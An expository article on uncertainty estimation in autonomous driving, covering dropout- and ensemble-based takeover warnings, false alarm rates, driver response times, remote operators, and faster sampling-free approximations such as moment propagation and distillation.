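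Night driving is less well covered. Chan and colleagues included some night and snow scenes among their road obstacles but did not score them separately. They also collected 85 images taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms, when a driver would particularly want a warning, but left them out of the experiments because they differed so much from the training data.

Methods have continued to improve on the public benchmarks. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) presents ContMAV, which ranked first on three of the five SegmentMeIfYouCan measures but fourth on AP. Benchmarks still had a gap in weather coverage when *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced ComsAmy, which the paper describes as the first benchmark designed to combine varied weather, complicated traffic scenes and many kinds of unknown object.

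### What a planner can do with a flagged region

When a car's detector is uncertain what an object is, the planner should discard the label but still treat the object as an obstacle. Miller and colleagues improved their detector's scores by rejecting uncertain detections. In one campus photograph, this removed four false detections of refrigerators on what was actually a drinks shelf. Applying the same threshold to the ordinary detector's softmax entropy removed every correct detection of a person. On a road, both the shelf and the person would still be in the car's way.

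A perception system can pass its uncertainty to the planner as an occupancy map, which gives the probability that each part of the road is blocked. McAllister and colleagues suggest weighting each object by the probability that it exists and spreading it over its possible positions. If a detection has a 50% chance of being real and, if real, a 20% chance of being in the car's lane, it adds a 10% chance that the lane is blocked. The planner can then compare the penalty for slowing down with the penalty for a collision, as the robots' planners did.

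If a flagged patch is in its lane, the car could also limit its speed so that it can stop in time. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 40 metres from speeds up to √(2 × 5 × 40), or 20 m/s. The car could also move slightly for a better view, or ask the driver to take over. It doesn't need to respond to a flagged patch on a building.

False alarms limit all of these responses. Even maximised entropy produced about one false alarm for every two images, and a car that braked for each would be unpleasant and possibly dangerous to follow. The planner could wait until a region has been flagged in several frames, but at 30 m/s the car loses 3 metres of stopping distance for every tenth of a second it waits.

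These perception experiments all scored labels or boxes on stored data, and none measured driving. McAllister and colleagues describe a turning car only as a thought experiment, but they recommend judging each module by its effect on crashes, ride comfort and journey efficiency. Mukhoti and Gal leave a metric based on driving decisions to future work. A suitable experiment would run the same planner with and without the uncertainty estimates, in scenes with unknown obstacles, and count both collisions and unnecessary stops.

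Pixel scores are a poor substitute for such a test. Flagging a third of a tree stump's pixels may be enough to make a car brake, even though the segmentation would score poorly. Flagging every pixel of a large, harmless object beside the road would raise the score without making the car safer.

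## Uncertainty in end-to-end driving as a signal for human takeover

An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into control commands, usually a steering angle, without separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Most learn by imitating recorded steering by a person or an automatic driver. Any disagreement between sampled versions of the network is about the control command itself, so no planner has to work out what the uncertainty means for the driving. Researchers have therefore tried using this disagreement to decide when a human should take over.

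### A crash warning three seconds ahead

Michelmore and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator in 2018. They added dropout to PilotNet, a small steering network from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and built two versions. One predicted the steering angle as a number, so they measured its uncertainty as the variance across dropout passes. The other sorted the angle into one of 200 quarter-degree classes, so they could also calculate mutual information. Both versions processed every frame 128 times, which a desktop computer could do at the simulator's six frames per second.

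For the first test, the team drew the predicted direction on 200 images as a straight line covering about three seconds of travel. They labelled the steering safe if the line stayed on the road. Mutual information separated unsafe from safe steering with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for variance. The two measures came from different networks that made different mistakes, so this comparison is not entirely clean. In the simulator, the network that predicted a number crashed about twice per lap, while the one that chose a class crashed at most once.

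In the second test, they let the car drive until it crashed, then examined the uncertainty in the seconds before the crash. Mutual information was most informative three seconds before a crash. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 73% of the moments that led to a crash and 28% of those that did not.

In the first five crashes, the uncertainty first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact, but the earliest crossings may have had nothing to do with the crashes. With a 28% false alarm rate, about 12 of the 42 frames in seven seconds would exceed the threshold even on a drive with no crash.

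### What a 28% false alarm rate means

At six frames per second, a car that is driving safely would raise about 100 false alarms a minute. Most frames are safe, so nearly all alarms would be false. If a share b of frames come three seconds before a crash, the chance that an alarm is correct is

P(crash | alarm) = 0.73b / (0.73b + 0.28(1 − b))

With one such frame in 1,000, about one alarm in 380 would be correct. With one in 100,000, still far too many crashes for a usable car, about one alarm in 38,000 would be correct. The AUC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common crashes are.

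A designer could set the alarm to sound only after several flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, requiring four would cut the false alarm rate from 28% to 0.6%, but also cut the detection rate from 73% to 28% and delay the warning by half a second. Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms would tend to come in runs and this rule would remove fewer of them.

Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms but misses more crashes. To average one false alarm an hour, the car could flag only about 0.005% of safe frames. A test with 200 labelled images cannot measure a rate that low, since one false alarm among them is 0.5%. A clinic can plan for an expert to read a fifth of its images, but a driver who gets an alarm every few seconds will probably switch it off or stop reacting to it.

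### Decision confidence and three levels of warning

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, designed a more graded system. They begin with a car that finds an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of the sampled networks steer left and half steer right, so the average points straight at the obstacle. Their controller instead takes the most likely steering class and measures how many sampled networks support it. The decision confidence is

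η = P(|f_W(x) − d| ≤ ε)

where d is the chosen steering command, f_W(x) is the command from a network with sampled weights W, and ε is a tolerance. If 55 of 100 sampled networks steer left and 45 steer right, the car chooses left with a confidence of 0.55.

| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | Up to 0.45 | Continue |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
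| 0.6 to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake safely and tell the operator to take control |

The team tested the system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a car that started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, a network trained with MFVI had an estimated safety probability of 0.00, so the car essentially always crashed. With the warnings, this rose to 0.90 (both estimates have a margin of 0.05). In the conditions the network had trained on, the safety probability was 1.00 and the car never asked for help. This matters because a car that stopped everywhere would also avoid the obstacle.

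This balance is much better than in the 2018 study, but the test was narrower. The team chose the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose in simulated approaches to an obstacle, and checked for unnecessary stops in only one familiar scene. No human took control in any run, so the 0.90 measures how well uncertainty triggered automatic slowing and braking. A real handover would add the driver's delays and mistakes.

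### Rain on the roundabout

The same study measured how often a car stayed within safe boundaries while taking the first exit of a roundabout. The networks had trained only in clear weather at noon. In addition to MC dropout and MFVI, the team used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method that approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough.

| Method | Conditions | Probability of staying safe |
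|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | All weathers | 0.77 |
| MFVI | All weathers | 0.91 |
| MC dropout | Without rain | 0.87 |
| MC dropout | All weathers | 0.58 |

MC dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, but Michelmore and colleagues write that it failed "catastrophically" in the rain. If they weighted two dry conditions and one rainy one equally, the drop from 0.87 to 0.58 would mean that it failed in every rainy run. The cars drove without the warning system in this test, so we cannot tell whether uncertainty would have risen in time to stop them. The medical experiments give reason to doubt that it would have, since MC dropout's uncertainty did not rise when retinal images came from another country.

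Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes the fewest assumptions about the posterior, yet driving was less safe with it than with MFVI. The team attributes this to its wide variance, which put more of its paths outside the boundaries. A more accurate posterior therefore does not guarantee better steering, although it may still give better warnings.

### What 738 samples guarantee

The "statistical guarantees" in the paper's title come from a bound on the number of samples. To estimate a probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of being further off, it is enough to take

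n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

samples. With θ and γ both at 0.05, this is 200 × ln 40, or 738 samples. The bound applies to both of the study's measures. For decision confidence, a sample is one draw of the network's weights. For safety, it is one simulated drive.

By the same formula, the 128 passes of the 2018 study would guarantee a confidence estimate only to within 0.12. That is more than the gap between the two warning thresholds, so a true confidence of 0.71 could trigger a severe warning. Taking 738 samples per frame requires less computation than 738 full passes, because only the last layers of the 2019 networks vary and the computer can run the earlier layers once per frame.

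The guarantee for decision confidence covers only the approximate posterior. Suppose every network that dropout can produce steers confidently off a wet road. The true decision confidence under dropout is then 1, and an estimate from 738 samples will be very close to it. More samples would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal the danger.

The safety estimate is similarly limited because it describes drives in a simulator. Its margin of 0.05 is also coarse for driving. If a car stayed safe in all 738 simulated drives, the bound would still allow one failure in 20, and a margin of 0.001 would require about 1.8 million drives. Tighter methods exist for cases with no observed failures. With these, 738 safe drives would be reasonable evidence for a failure rate below about 0.4%, though a rate of 0.4% would still mean one failure in every 250 roundabouts.

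### Blending the driver's steering with the network's

A handover can also be gradual. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, propose mixing two steering commands according to the network's uncertainty:

u = (1 − s) × u_network + s × u_human

s = κ × variance of the network's output

The network does almost all the steering when the variance is low, and the driver's share s grows as the variance rises. The constant κ sets how quickly s grows and depends on the dropout rate, which also affects the variance.

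The team trained its network on more than seven hours of driving in a Toyota Prius, on many road types and in varied weather. The network used spatial dropout, which switches off whole feature maps instead of single units. A feature map records where one visual pattern occurs in the image, and its neighbouring values are so similar that switching off a few changes little. Variance was higher on tight bends, which were rare in the training data, than on straight roads.

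Amini and colleagues report no trial of the shared controller, and its formula suggests problems. If κ is too large, s can exceed 1, which reverses the sign of the network's command unless the software caps s. If the driver is not steering and the system treats this as a command to go straight, an s of 0.3 makes the car turn 30% less sharply than the network's command specifies. This would happen mainly on tight bends, where the variance is highest.

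Blending also brings back the problem of the obstacle in the road. If the network steers left around it while the driver steers right, and s is 0.5, the car goes straight ahead. In most emergencies, giving one of them full control would be safer.

### Replanning before asking for help

The car may not need to ask a human if it can find an action that all of its sampled networks rate as reasonable. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, developed a planner that looks for such an action. It mainly uses a deep ensemble, although they also tried MC dropout. Each network is trained on expert driving and scores a proposed path by the log of the likelihood that an expert would drive it. The variance of these scores measures uncertainty.

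Suppose three networks score three paths through an unfamiliar junction.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left | −1 | −9 | −2 | −4 | −9 |
| Sharp right | −8 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −8 |
| Slow and straight | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

No network ranks the slow path first, but that path has the highest average score and the highest minimum score across the networks. A planner using only the first network would turn sharply left, even though the second network assigns a very low probability to an expert taking that path.

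Filos and colleagues trained on one simulated town in CARLA and tested on road layouts not found in that town. A drive counted as a success if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
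| Ensemble, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The three ensemble planners differ only in how they combine the scores, so the rise from 6% to 42% on roundabouts comes from caution rather than better networks. Averaging the scores worked about as well as taking the lowest one, which suggests the planner does not have to be extremely pessimistic. Each percentage comes from 40 to 70 drives, so the small differences between these two planners mean little.

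Even the best planner failed on more than half of the roundabout drives. The team therefore added a version that requests a path from an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold, then uses that path for further training. Success rates rose with the number of paths supplied. However, the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which is always ready and responds immediately. The experiment shows that the paths were useful for training, but it did not test whether a person could have supplied them in time.

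The threshold also came from a target rate of missed dangers, and that target determined the number of takeover requests. For a human driver, the number of requests matters as much as the number of misses.

### Disagreement without danger

Sampled networks may disagree because the scene is unfamiliar or because it allows several good choices. On an empty road with a parked van ahead, a car could pass the van on the left or stop behind it. If 55% of sampled networks predict passing and 45% predict stopping, the decision confidence is below 0.6, so the 2019 system would brake and call for a driver even though both choices are safe.

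*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of takeover rules used in training. A stronger driving program, the expert, watches a "student" network drive in simulation and takes over when necessary. Some earlier methods triggered the takeover when the student and expert chose different actions. But different actions do not necessarily mean danger, because several manoeuvres can be valid. Taking over too early also prevents the student from reaching the situations it most needs to learn from. The same reasoning applies to disagreement between weight samples, although the disagreement here is between two drivers.

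RoG-DAgger instead checks what would happen next.

1. When the expert predicts a collision and calls for emergency braking, the system simulates braking along the planned path.
2. If braking would prevent the collision, the student stays in control.
3. If not, the system searches for a different path and speed that would. If it finds one, the expert takes over, either at once or, in less urgent cases, after repeated confirmation.
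4. If it finds none and a collision is imminent, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The researchers then compared triggers on the same recorded drives, without letting any of them intervene. They counted a trigger as well timed if it first fired in the last two seconds before a collision. On drives that ended in a collision, 82% of the new trigger's activations were well timed, and it fired in time for 65% of the collisions. The best alternative, which predicted collisions by assuming constant speeds, achieved 51% and 50%. The new trigger also fired a third to half as often on drives without a collision.

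These results support checking for danger directly, but a real car could not copy the method exactly. The expert reads the positions of other vehicles from the simulator, and the simulation assumes that those vehicles will not react. The 82% comes only from drives that ended in a collision, so it is weak evidence of how often an alarm would be correct in ordinary traffic. Zhong and colleagues timed the trigger to let the student reach critical situations while the expert, which is a program, could still correct its driving. A human driver would probably need an earlier warning.

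*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check that needs only a camera. The system steers a delivery robot on pavements, with a remote operator available. In offline tests, software projects the robot's planned path onto the camera image, allowing for the robot's width, and a separate network marks the areas the robot cannot cross. If more than 10% of the path overlaps those areas, the software flags the need for human takeover.

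If the planned path covers 20,000 pixels of the image and 2,500 of them lie on a wall, the overlap is 12.5% and the operator gets a request, regardless of how certain the steering network was about the path. But a thin post that covers 4% of the path would not trigger a request, and neither would an obstacle that the second network failed to mark. This explicit check reduces alarms about harmless disagreements, but it depends on perception, as do the uncertainty estimates in the previous section.

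A car could combine the two signals by continuing when its sampled networks predict different paths but all of them are clear, and slowing down when one of the likely paths leads to a collision. None of these studies tested that combination.

### Whether a driver can respond in time

Michelmore and colleagues (2018) suggested that three seconds could be enough to take appropriate action, but that seems optimistic for a human takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites research by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control in non-urgent situations. Drivers may react faster in an emergency, and a meta-analysis of 129 studies found that takeover time also depends on what drivers were doing and how the car alerts them.

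Suppose a car warns its driver three seconds before it would hit a stationary object. The driver takes 1.9 seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s².

| Speed | Distance at the warning | Distance left when braking starts | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | 20 m | 7 m | 4.5 m |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 45 m | 16.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 90 m | 33 m | 90 m |

At about 15 mph, the speed in the simulator, a driver who reacted quickly could just avoid the crash. Above about 25 mph (11 m/s), even this driver would hit the object unless they could steer around it. A driver who needed more than three seconds to react would not brake before the crash at any speed. If the car instead braked automatically at the moment of the warning, it could stop in time at all three speeds, though only just at the highest. A car that detects danger a few seconds ahead should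 therefore start braking before the driver responds, as the 2019 system does at its severe warning level.

Taking control does not end the danger immediately either. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Drivers typically needed about two seconds to resolve the conflict, and roughly a quarter of conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

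These drivers had decided for themselves to intervene, and in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering they acted before the automation switched off. They were presumably already watching the road. In conditional automation, the driver may do something else but has to take over on request, and a driver who has to look up from a film will probably do worse.

Some of the most dangerous cases might also have produced no warning. In about 30% of the 323 cases of rapid closing that Wang and Zhou reviewed, video showed a vehicle that was missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded signals. Like the thin branches that the forest drone's camera missed, such a vehicle might cause no disagreement among sampled networks.

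A car also has to estimate whether its driver is ready. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car. A driver approaching roadworks may look up and say "I'm ready" without knowing which lane is closed. The car could ask which lane is open, but answering takes time and attention that the driver may need for the manoeuvre. Feng argues that a car should plan its questions and its driving together, so it always has a safe action available while it waits for an answer.

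A successful takeover depends on both the warning and the driver. If a system warns of 73% of dangers and 80% of drivers respond well enough, and the two are independent, takeovers would prevent about 58% of crashes. Frequent false alarms would probably make fewer drivers respond well.

### When the car has no driver

A driverless taxi has to handle an uncertain situation itself or get help from a remote worker. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that Waymo is bringing driverless cars to 15 US cities and that its vehicles keep encountering situations they have no set response for. Stopping until help arrives can create a new danger. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency services.

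False alarms would also determine how many remote workers a company needs. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds to handle. If 100 cars each make one request an hour, they create 50 minutes of work, almost enough to occupy one person. If each car makes one every ten minutes, the company needs five people, and more if no car is to wait when several requests arrive at once. At the 2018 study's false alarm rate, every car would need its own operator.

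Remote operators can save time by giving a robot instructions instead of steering it. With AURA, they can type a command, draw a path on the camera image or point an arrow. Ma and colleagues estimated the workload on 29 recorded scenarios, assuming that each full takeover lasts two seconds. Operators would be in control 22.4% of the time if they had to steer the robot at every takeover, but only 7.7% if they could draw a path. In a pilot on 2.8 kilometres of real routes, operators were in control 1.7% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the best of three other systems.

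Remote takeover is easier for pavement robots than for cars, because a slow robot can usually stop and wait for an instruction. A car at 30 m/s needs six seconds to stop at 5 m/s², and would have to begin braking before a remote worker had understood the scene. Remote help is therefore better suited to a car that has stopped safely and cannot plan a way forward than to one about to crash.

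## Estimating dropout uncertainty without repeated passes

MC dropout needs many passes through a network, and a moving vehicle may not have time for them. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation in Videos* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) reports timings for Bayesian SegNet, the street-scene network described earlier, on a desktop graphics card. One pass took 40 milliseconds and 50 passes took 2 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 60 metres. At the same rate, ten passes would take 0.4 seconds, and the car would travel 12 metres.

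Repeated passes are more practical with smaller networks, such as those in the pedestrian-avoiding vehicle, which used 100 passes, and the driving controller, which used 128. But a planner may need a separate estimate for each candidate motion. The drone planner ORACLE, for example, makes 1,600 predictions per decision.

Fewer passes make the estimate noisier. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, a standard deviation calculated from ten passes is typically off by about 24%, compared with 10% for 50 passes.

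The simplest remedy is to use dropout only in the last layers and repeat only those, as the 2019 driving study did. If the last layers account for 5% of the computation, 50 passes take about as much computation as 3.5 ordinary ones (0.95 + 50 × 0.05). The drawback, as in the glaucoma study, is that all the passes share the same image features.

### Carrying a mean and a variance through each layer

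Moment propagation replaces the random passes with a calculation of each unit's mean m and variance v over all possible dropout masks. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (Brach, Sick and Dürr, 2020) gives rules for the three types of layer in a simple network. The versions below are for the common form of dropout that divides each surviving value by the keep probability r to keep the mean the same.

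A dropout layer leaves m unchanged and turns v into

v / r + m² × (1 − r) / r

A linear layer with weights wᵢ and bias b gives

mean = Σᵢ wᵢ mᵢ + b

variance = Σᵢ wᵢ² vᵢ

A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, gives

mean = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

variance = (m² + v) Φ(m/s) + m s φ(m/s) − mean²

where s is the square root of v, Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal number is below a, and φ(a) is the height of the normal curve at a. Only dropout creates new variance. The other layers transform the variance they receive.

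For example, suppose a unit has inputs 1 and 2 with no initial variance, weights 0.5 and −0.25, no bias and a keep probability of 0.8. Dropout gives the inputs variances of 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 and 4 × 0.25 = 1. The linear step gives a mean of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and a variance of 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.0625 × 1 = 0.125. Both values are exact. With only two inputs, one can list every mask to see what the ReLU does.

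| Inputs kept | Chance | Value before the ReLU | Value after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.16 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Only the second | 0.16 | −0.625 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The true mean after the ReLU is 0.100 and the true variance is 0.053. The formulas give 0.141 and 0.043, so the mean is 41% too high and the variance about 19% too low. The formulas treat the value before the ReLU as Gaussian, which would make it positive half the time, but it is actually positive only 16% of the time. A Gaussian would fit much better for a unit with hundreds of inputs of similar importance.

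The linear rule also assumes that the inputs vary independently. That holds in the example because dropout draws a separate mask for each input, but units in later layers share inputs, so they tend to vary together. Suppose 100 units fluctuate identically, each with a variance of 1, and the next unit averages them. The average has a variance of 1, but the rule gives 100 × 0.01² × 1, or 0.01. If the next unit instead subtracts one of these units from another, the true variance is 0, but the rule gives 2.

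### What propagation preserved

Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, avoid the independence assumption in small networks by tracking the covariance of every pair of units. A linear layer with weight matrix W transforms the covariance matrix C into exactly W C Wᵀ. Tracking every covariance is impractical for images, because a single feature map of 360 by 480 values would need about 30 billion of them. For convolutional networks, Postels and colleagues therefore keep only the variances.

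On nine small regression datasets, propagation took 0.06 seconds, while 10,000 dropout passes took 3.3 to 5.1 seconds. Its predictions were about as good on most of the datasets. On one dataset, propagation took as long as about 175 passes. Because a small network can process many samples quickly, propagation may save no time over the 10 to 100 passes a robot might use. Judged against a run of 10,000 passes, propagation estimated the standard deviation more accurately than 500 passes did, but about 100 passes were enough to estimate the mean more accurately than propagation.

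On Bayesian SegNet, the propagated uncertainty map looked much like the one from 50 passes, and the share of misclassified pixels rose similarly from the least to the most uncertain pixels. But the propagated values were far too small. The average gap between the two variances was 94% of the average sampled variance. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the independence assumption, because the last dropout layer was far from the output and the error could grow through many layers. Such a map could still rank pixels by uncertainty, but a threshold chosen for sampled uncertainty would miss most of the pixels it was meant to flag.

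They then tested whether propagation reveals unfamiliar objects. They trained a SegNet with dropout only before the final layer and left pedestrians and cyclists out of the training classes. Average uncertainty rose most for the two missing classes, compared with a network trained on every class. This is encouraging, but they did not report how many pedestrians an uncertainty threshold would have flagged or how many false alarms it would have raised.

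Brach and colleagues compared their formulas with 10,000 passes on the same nine regression datasets. Prediction errors were nearly identical, and the predicted distributions were about as good except on a ship-propulsion dataset, where both groups' methods did clearly worse than sampling. Propagation took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds, while sampling took 2 to 31 seconds. They describe the speedup as roughly equal to the number of passes, but these times give a factor of about 50 to 630. All their tests used fully connected networks that predict a number, so the results provide little evidence about image classifiers.

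### Training a student on the dropout samples

A second network can also learn to predict the spread of predictions across dropout passes. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call the original dropout network the teacher and the second network the student in *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*.

1. Train the teacher with dropout in the usual way.
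2. For each training image, run the teacher five times with different masks.
3. Train the student, which has no dropout, to output a mean μ and a variance v for each class score. For a teacher score y, its loss is (y − μ)² / (2v) + ½ log v.
4. Add the ordinary loss on the true labels, so that the student does not learn only from noisy samples.
5. In use, run the student once, draw 50 sets of scores from its predicted Gaussians, and apply the softmax to each set. This last step takes very little time.

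If the teacher's five scores for "car" are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, their mean and variance are both 2, so the loss in step 3 is lowest when μ and v are both 2.

The teacher's uncertainty may be unusually low on its own training images, so a student trained only on those images can learn to underestimate uncertainty. Shen and colleagues therefore randomly changed the colours and brightness of the student's images. Without this step, the student ranked errors about 37% worse on CamVid street scenes.

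The table compares 50 teacher passes with one student pass. The ranking error measures how far the remaining error is above that of a perfect ranking as pixels are removed from most to least uncertain. Lower values are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Time, teacher | Time, student | Ranking error, teacher | Ranking error, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, CamVid | 1.6 s | 0.078 s | 1.47 | 1.60 |
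| Everyday photographs, Pascal VOC | 0.51 s | 0.028 s | 4.35 | 3.82 |
| Depth indoors, NYU | 0.73 s | 0.016 s | 6.01 | 6.06 |
| Depth on roads, KITTI | 0.28 s | 0.007 s | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The student was 18 to 46 times as fast as the teacher and ranked errors about as well overall. It also labelled pixels slightly more accurately on both segmentation tasks. On CamVid, it still took more than twice as long per frame as a 30-frame-per-second camera allows.

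The student's variance is itself a prediction by an ordinary network, so it could be confidently wrong for an unfamiliar image. Shen and colleagues tested this by applying the CamVid networks to Cityscapes, whose images come from other cities. Both networks did poorly, but the student did better than the teacher on every measure. When Shen and colleagues left out pedestrians and cyclists, as in the earlier propagation test, the student's uncertainty also rose more for those classes than the teacher's. They do not know why the student was more robust. One suggestion is that learning from varied answers makes its outputs less confident.

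### Reusing the previous video frames

Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a car can spread the dropout passes over time. Huang and colleagues run one pass on each frame, with a new mask, and average the result with earlier ones. Because objects move between frames, a separate network estimates the optical flow, the distance and direction each pixel has moved. The software shifts the previous average accordingly and then calculates

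new average = α × current output + (1 − α) × shifted previous average

With α at 0.2, the average has about as much random noise as an average of nine equally weighted passes. If the shifted frame does not match the new one at some pixel, the flow estimate there is probably wrong, and the software raises α to 0.7, which is equivalent to averaging only about two passes.

The estimate is therefore least reliable around objects that are moving fast or have just come into view. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. For one pixel, the previous average gives "road" a probability of 1, and the current pass gives "pedestrian" a probability of 1. The new average is 0.7 for pedestrian and 0.3 for road, which has an entropy of 0.61 nats, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. The pixel looks very uncertain although the network was confident both times. This might usefully make the car more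 cautious, but it would also cause false alarms around harmless moving objects.

On CamVid, the video method took 0.18 seconds per frame instead of 2 seconds for 50 passes, and mIoU fell from 63.7% to 62.5%. Optical flow took 0.13 of the 0.18 seconds. Four ordinary dropout passes would also fit within 0.18 seconds. With a larger network, the time fell from 11.72 seconds to 0.37. Five dropout passes through that network were as accurate as the video method and took 1.17 seconds. The paper describes the method as ten times faster than five passes, but these times make it about three times faster.

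Video averaging preserved some measures of uncertainty better than others. Huang and colleagues ranked whole frames by uncertainty and by actual error, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With SegNet and predictive entropy, the correlation was 0.66 for the video method and 0.65 for 50 passes. With mutual information, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.67.

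### Propagation in larger networks

Research from 2025 and 2026 applies propagation mainly to networks that learn a Gaussian distribution for each weight, not to networks with dropout. The linear rule then needs extra terms for the variance of the weights, but the principle is the same.

Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) extended variance propagation to transformers in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which divide a layer's values by their spread. An earlier method calculated that spread from the means alone, but the new one also includes the propagated variances. It then uses a few scale factors, fitted on held-out data, to correct the errors that build up from layer to layer.

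The table shows the share of cases each method could answer while keeping the error rate below 1%. The single pass sets every weight to its mean.

| Task | Single pass | Four sampled passes | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 23.7% | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 52.8% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Questions about photographs, VQAv2 | 22.1% | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| Visual reasoning, NLVR2 | 17.1% | 21.8% | 23.5% |

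Propagation took two to three times as long as a single pass and needed about twice the memory. It did at least as well as four samples on every task. On ImageNet, though, it could answer almost exactly as many cases as the single pass. A designer should therefore check whether a Bayesian estimate helps before working to speed it up.

Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, ran single-pass propagation on the small ARM processors common in embedded devices. They report that it was up to 3,900 times as fast as 30 sampled passes. That figure comes from a tiny network, where the time fell from 598 milliseconds to 0.15. But an ordinary pass through the same network took 0.094 milliseconds with optimised code, so 30 of them would take about 2.8 milliseconds. Most of the reported gain therefore seems to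 come from better software, although drawing random weights would add some time to each pass.

For ResNet-18, a more realistic image network, propagation took 158 milliseconds on the fastest processor, compared with 13 for an optimised ordinary pass. An equally well-optimised sampler might complete about ten passes in those 158 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 91%, and the network became better at recognising images from another collection. But on CINIC-10, a harder set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 62.7%, and further training raised it only to 63.9%. Klein and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian assumption is too restrictive for more complex predictions.

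### Faster hardware for sampling

Dedicated hardware still runs repeated samples, but it can run them faster. *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) describes a design for a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The design ran three dropout samples about 13 times as fast as a graphics processor for a small network and 4.5 times as fast for a larger one.

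*A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (Enciso, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip designed for drones that search for missing people. The chip generates random numbers inside the memory that stores the weights, which saves the energy of moving them. Only the last layer is Bayesian, and the chip samples it 20 times. The estimated processing time is 13.8 milliseconds per frame, excluding a few operations that need a separate processor.

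They tested the network on stored aerial photographs, defining risk as the chance of missing a person. The area under its risk-coverage curve was 0.22, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary network. It also did better than the ordinary network on photographs with artificial fog, frost, snow or motion blur. The speed and energy figures combine measurements of individual transistors with circuit simulations, and no drone flew with the chip.

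The proposed drone would ignore uncertain detections, because descending to check each one uses up its battery. It might therefore fly past a person half hidden by bushes if the network is uncertain about the detection. A clinic does the opposite when it gives uncertain cases more attention.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Time, sampling to faster method | Extra training | Effect on quality |
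|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation, Brach and colleagues | 2–31 s to 0.04–0.05 s (10,000 passes) | None | Little change on eight of nine datasets |
| Student network, Shen and colleagues | 1.6 s to 0.078 s (50 passes) | A second network | Slightly better labels, slightly worse ranking of errors |
| Video frames, Huang and colleagues | 2.00 s to 0.18 s (50 passes) | None, but needs an optical flow network | mIoU down 1.2 points |
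| Gaussian weights, Wieczorek and colleagues | Four passes to between two and three | A few scale factors | Slightly better than four samples |
| Gaussian weights, Klein and colleagues | 14.7 s to 0.158 s (30 passes) | Rescaling and optional further training | Little change on CIFAR-10, 18 points less accurate on CINIC-10 |

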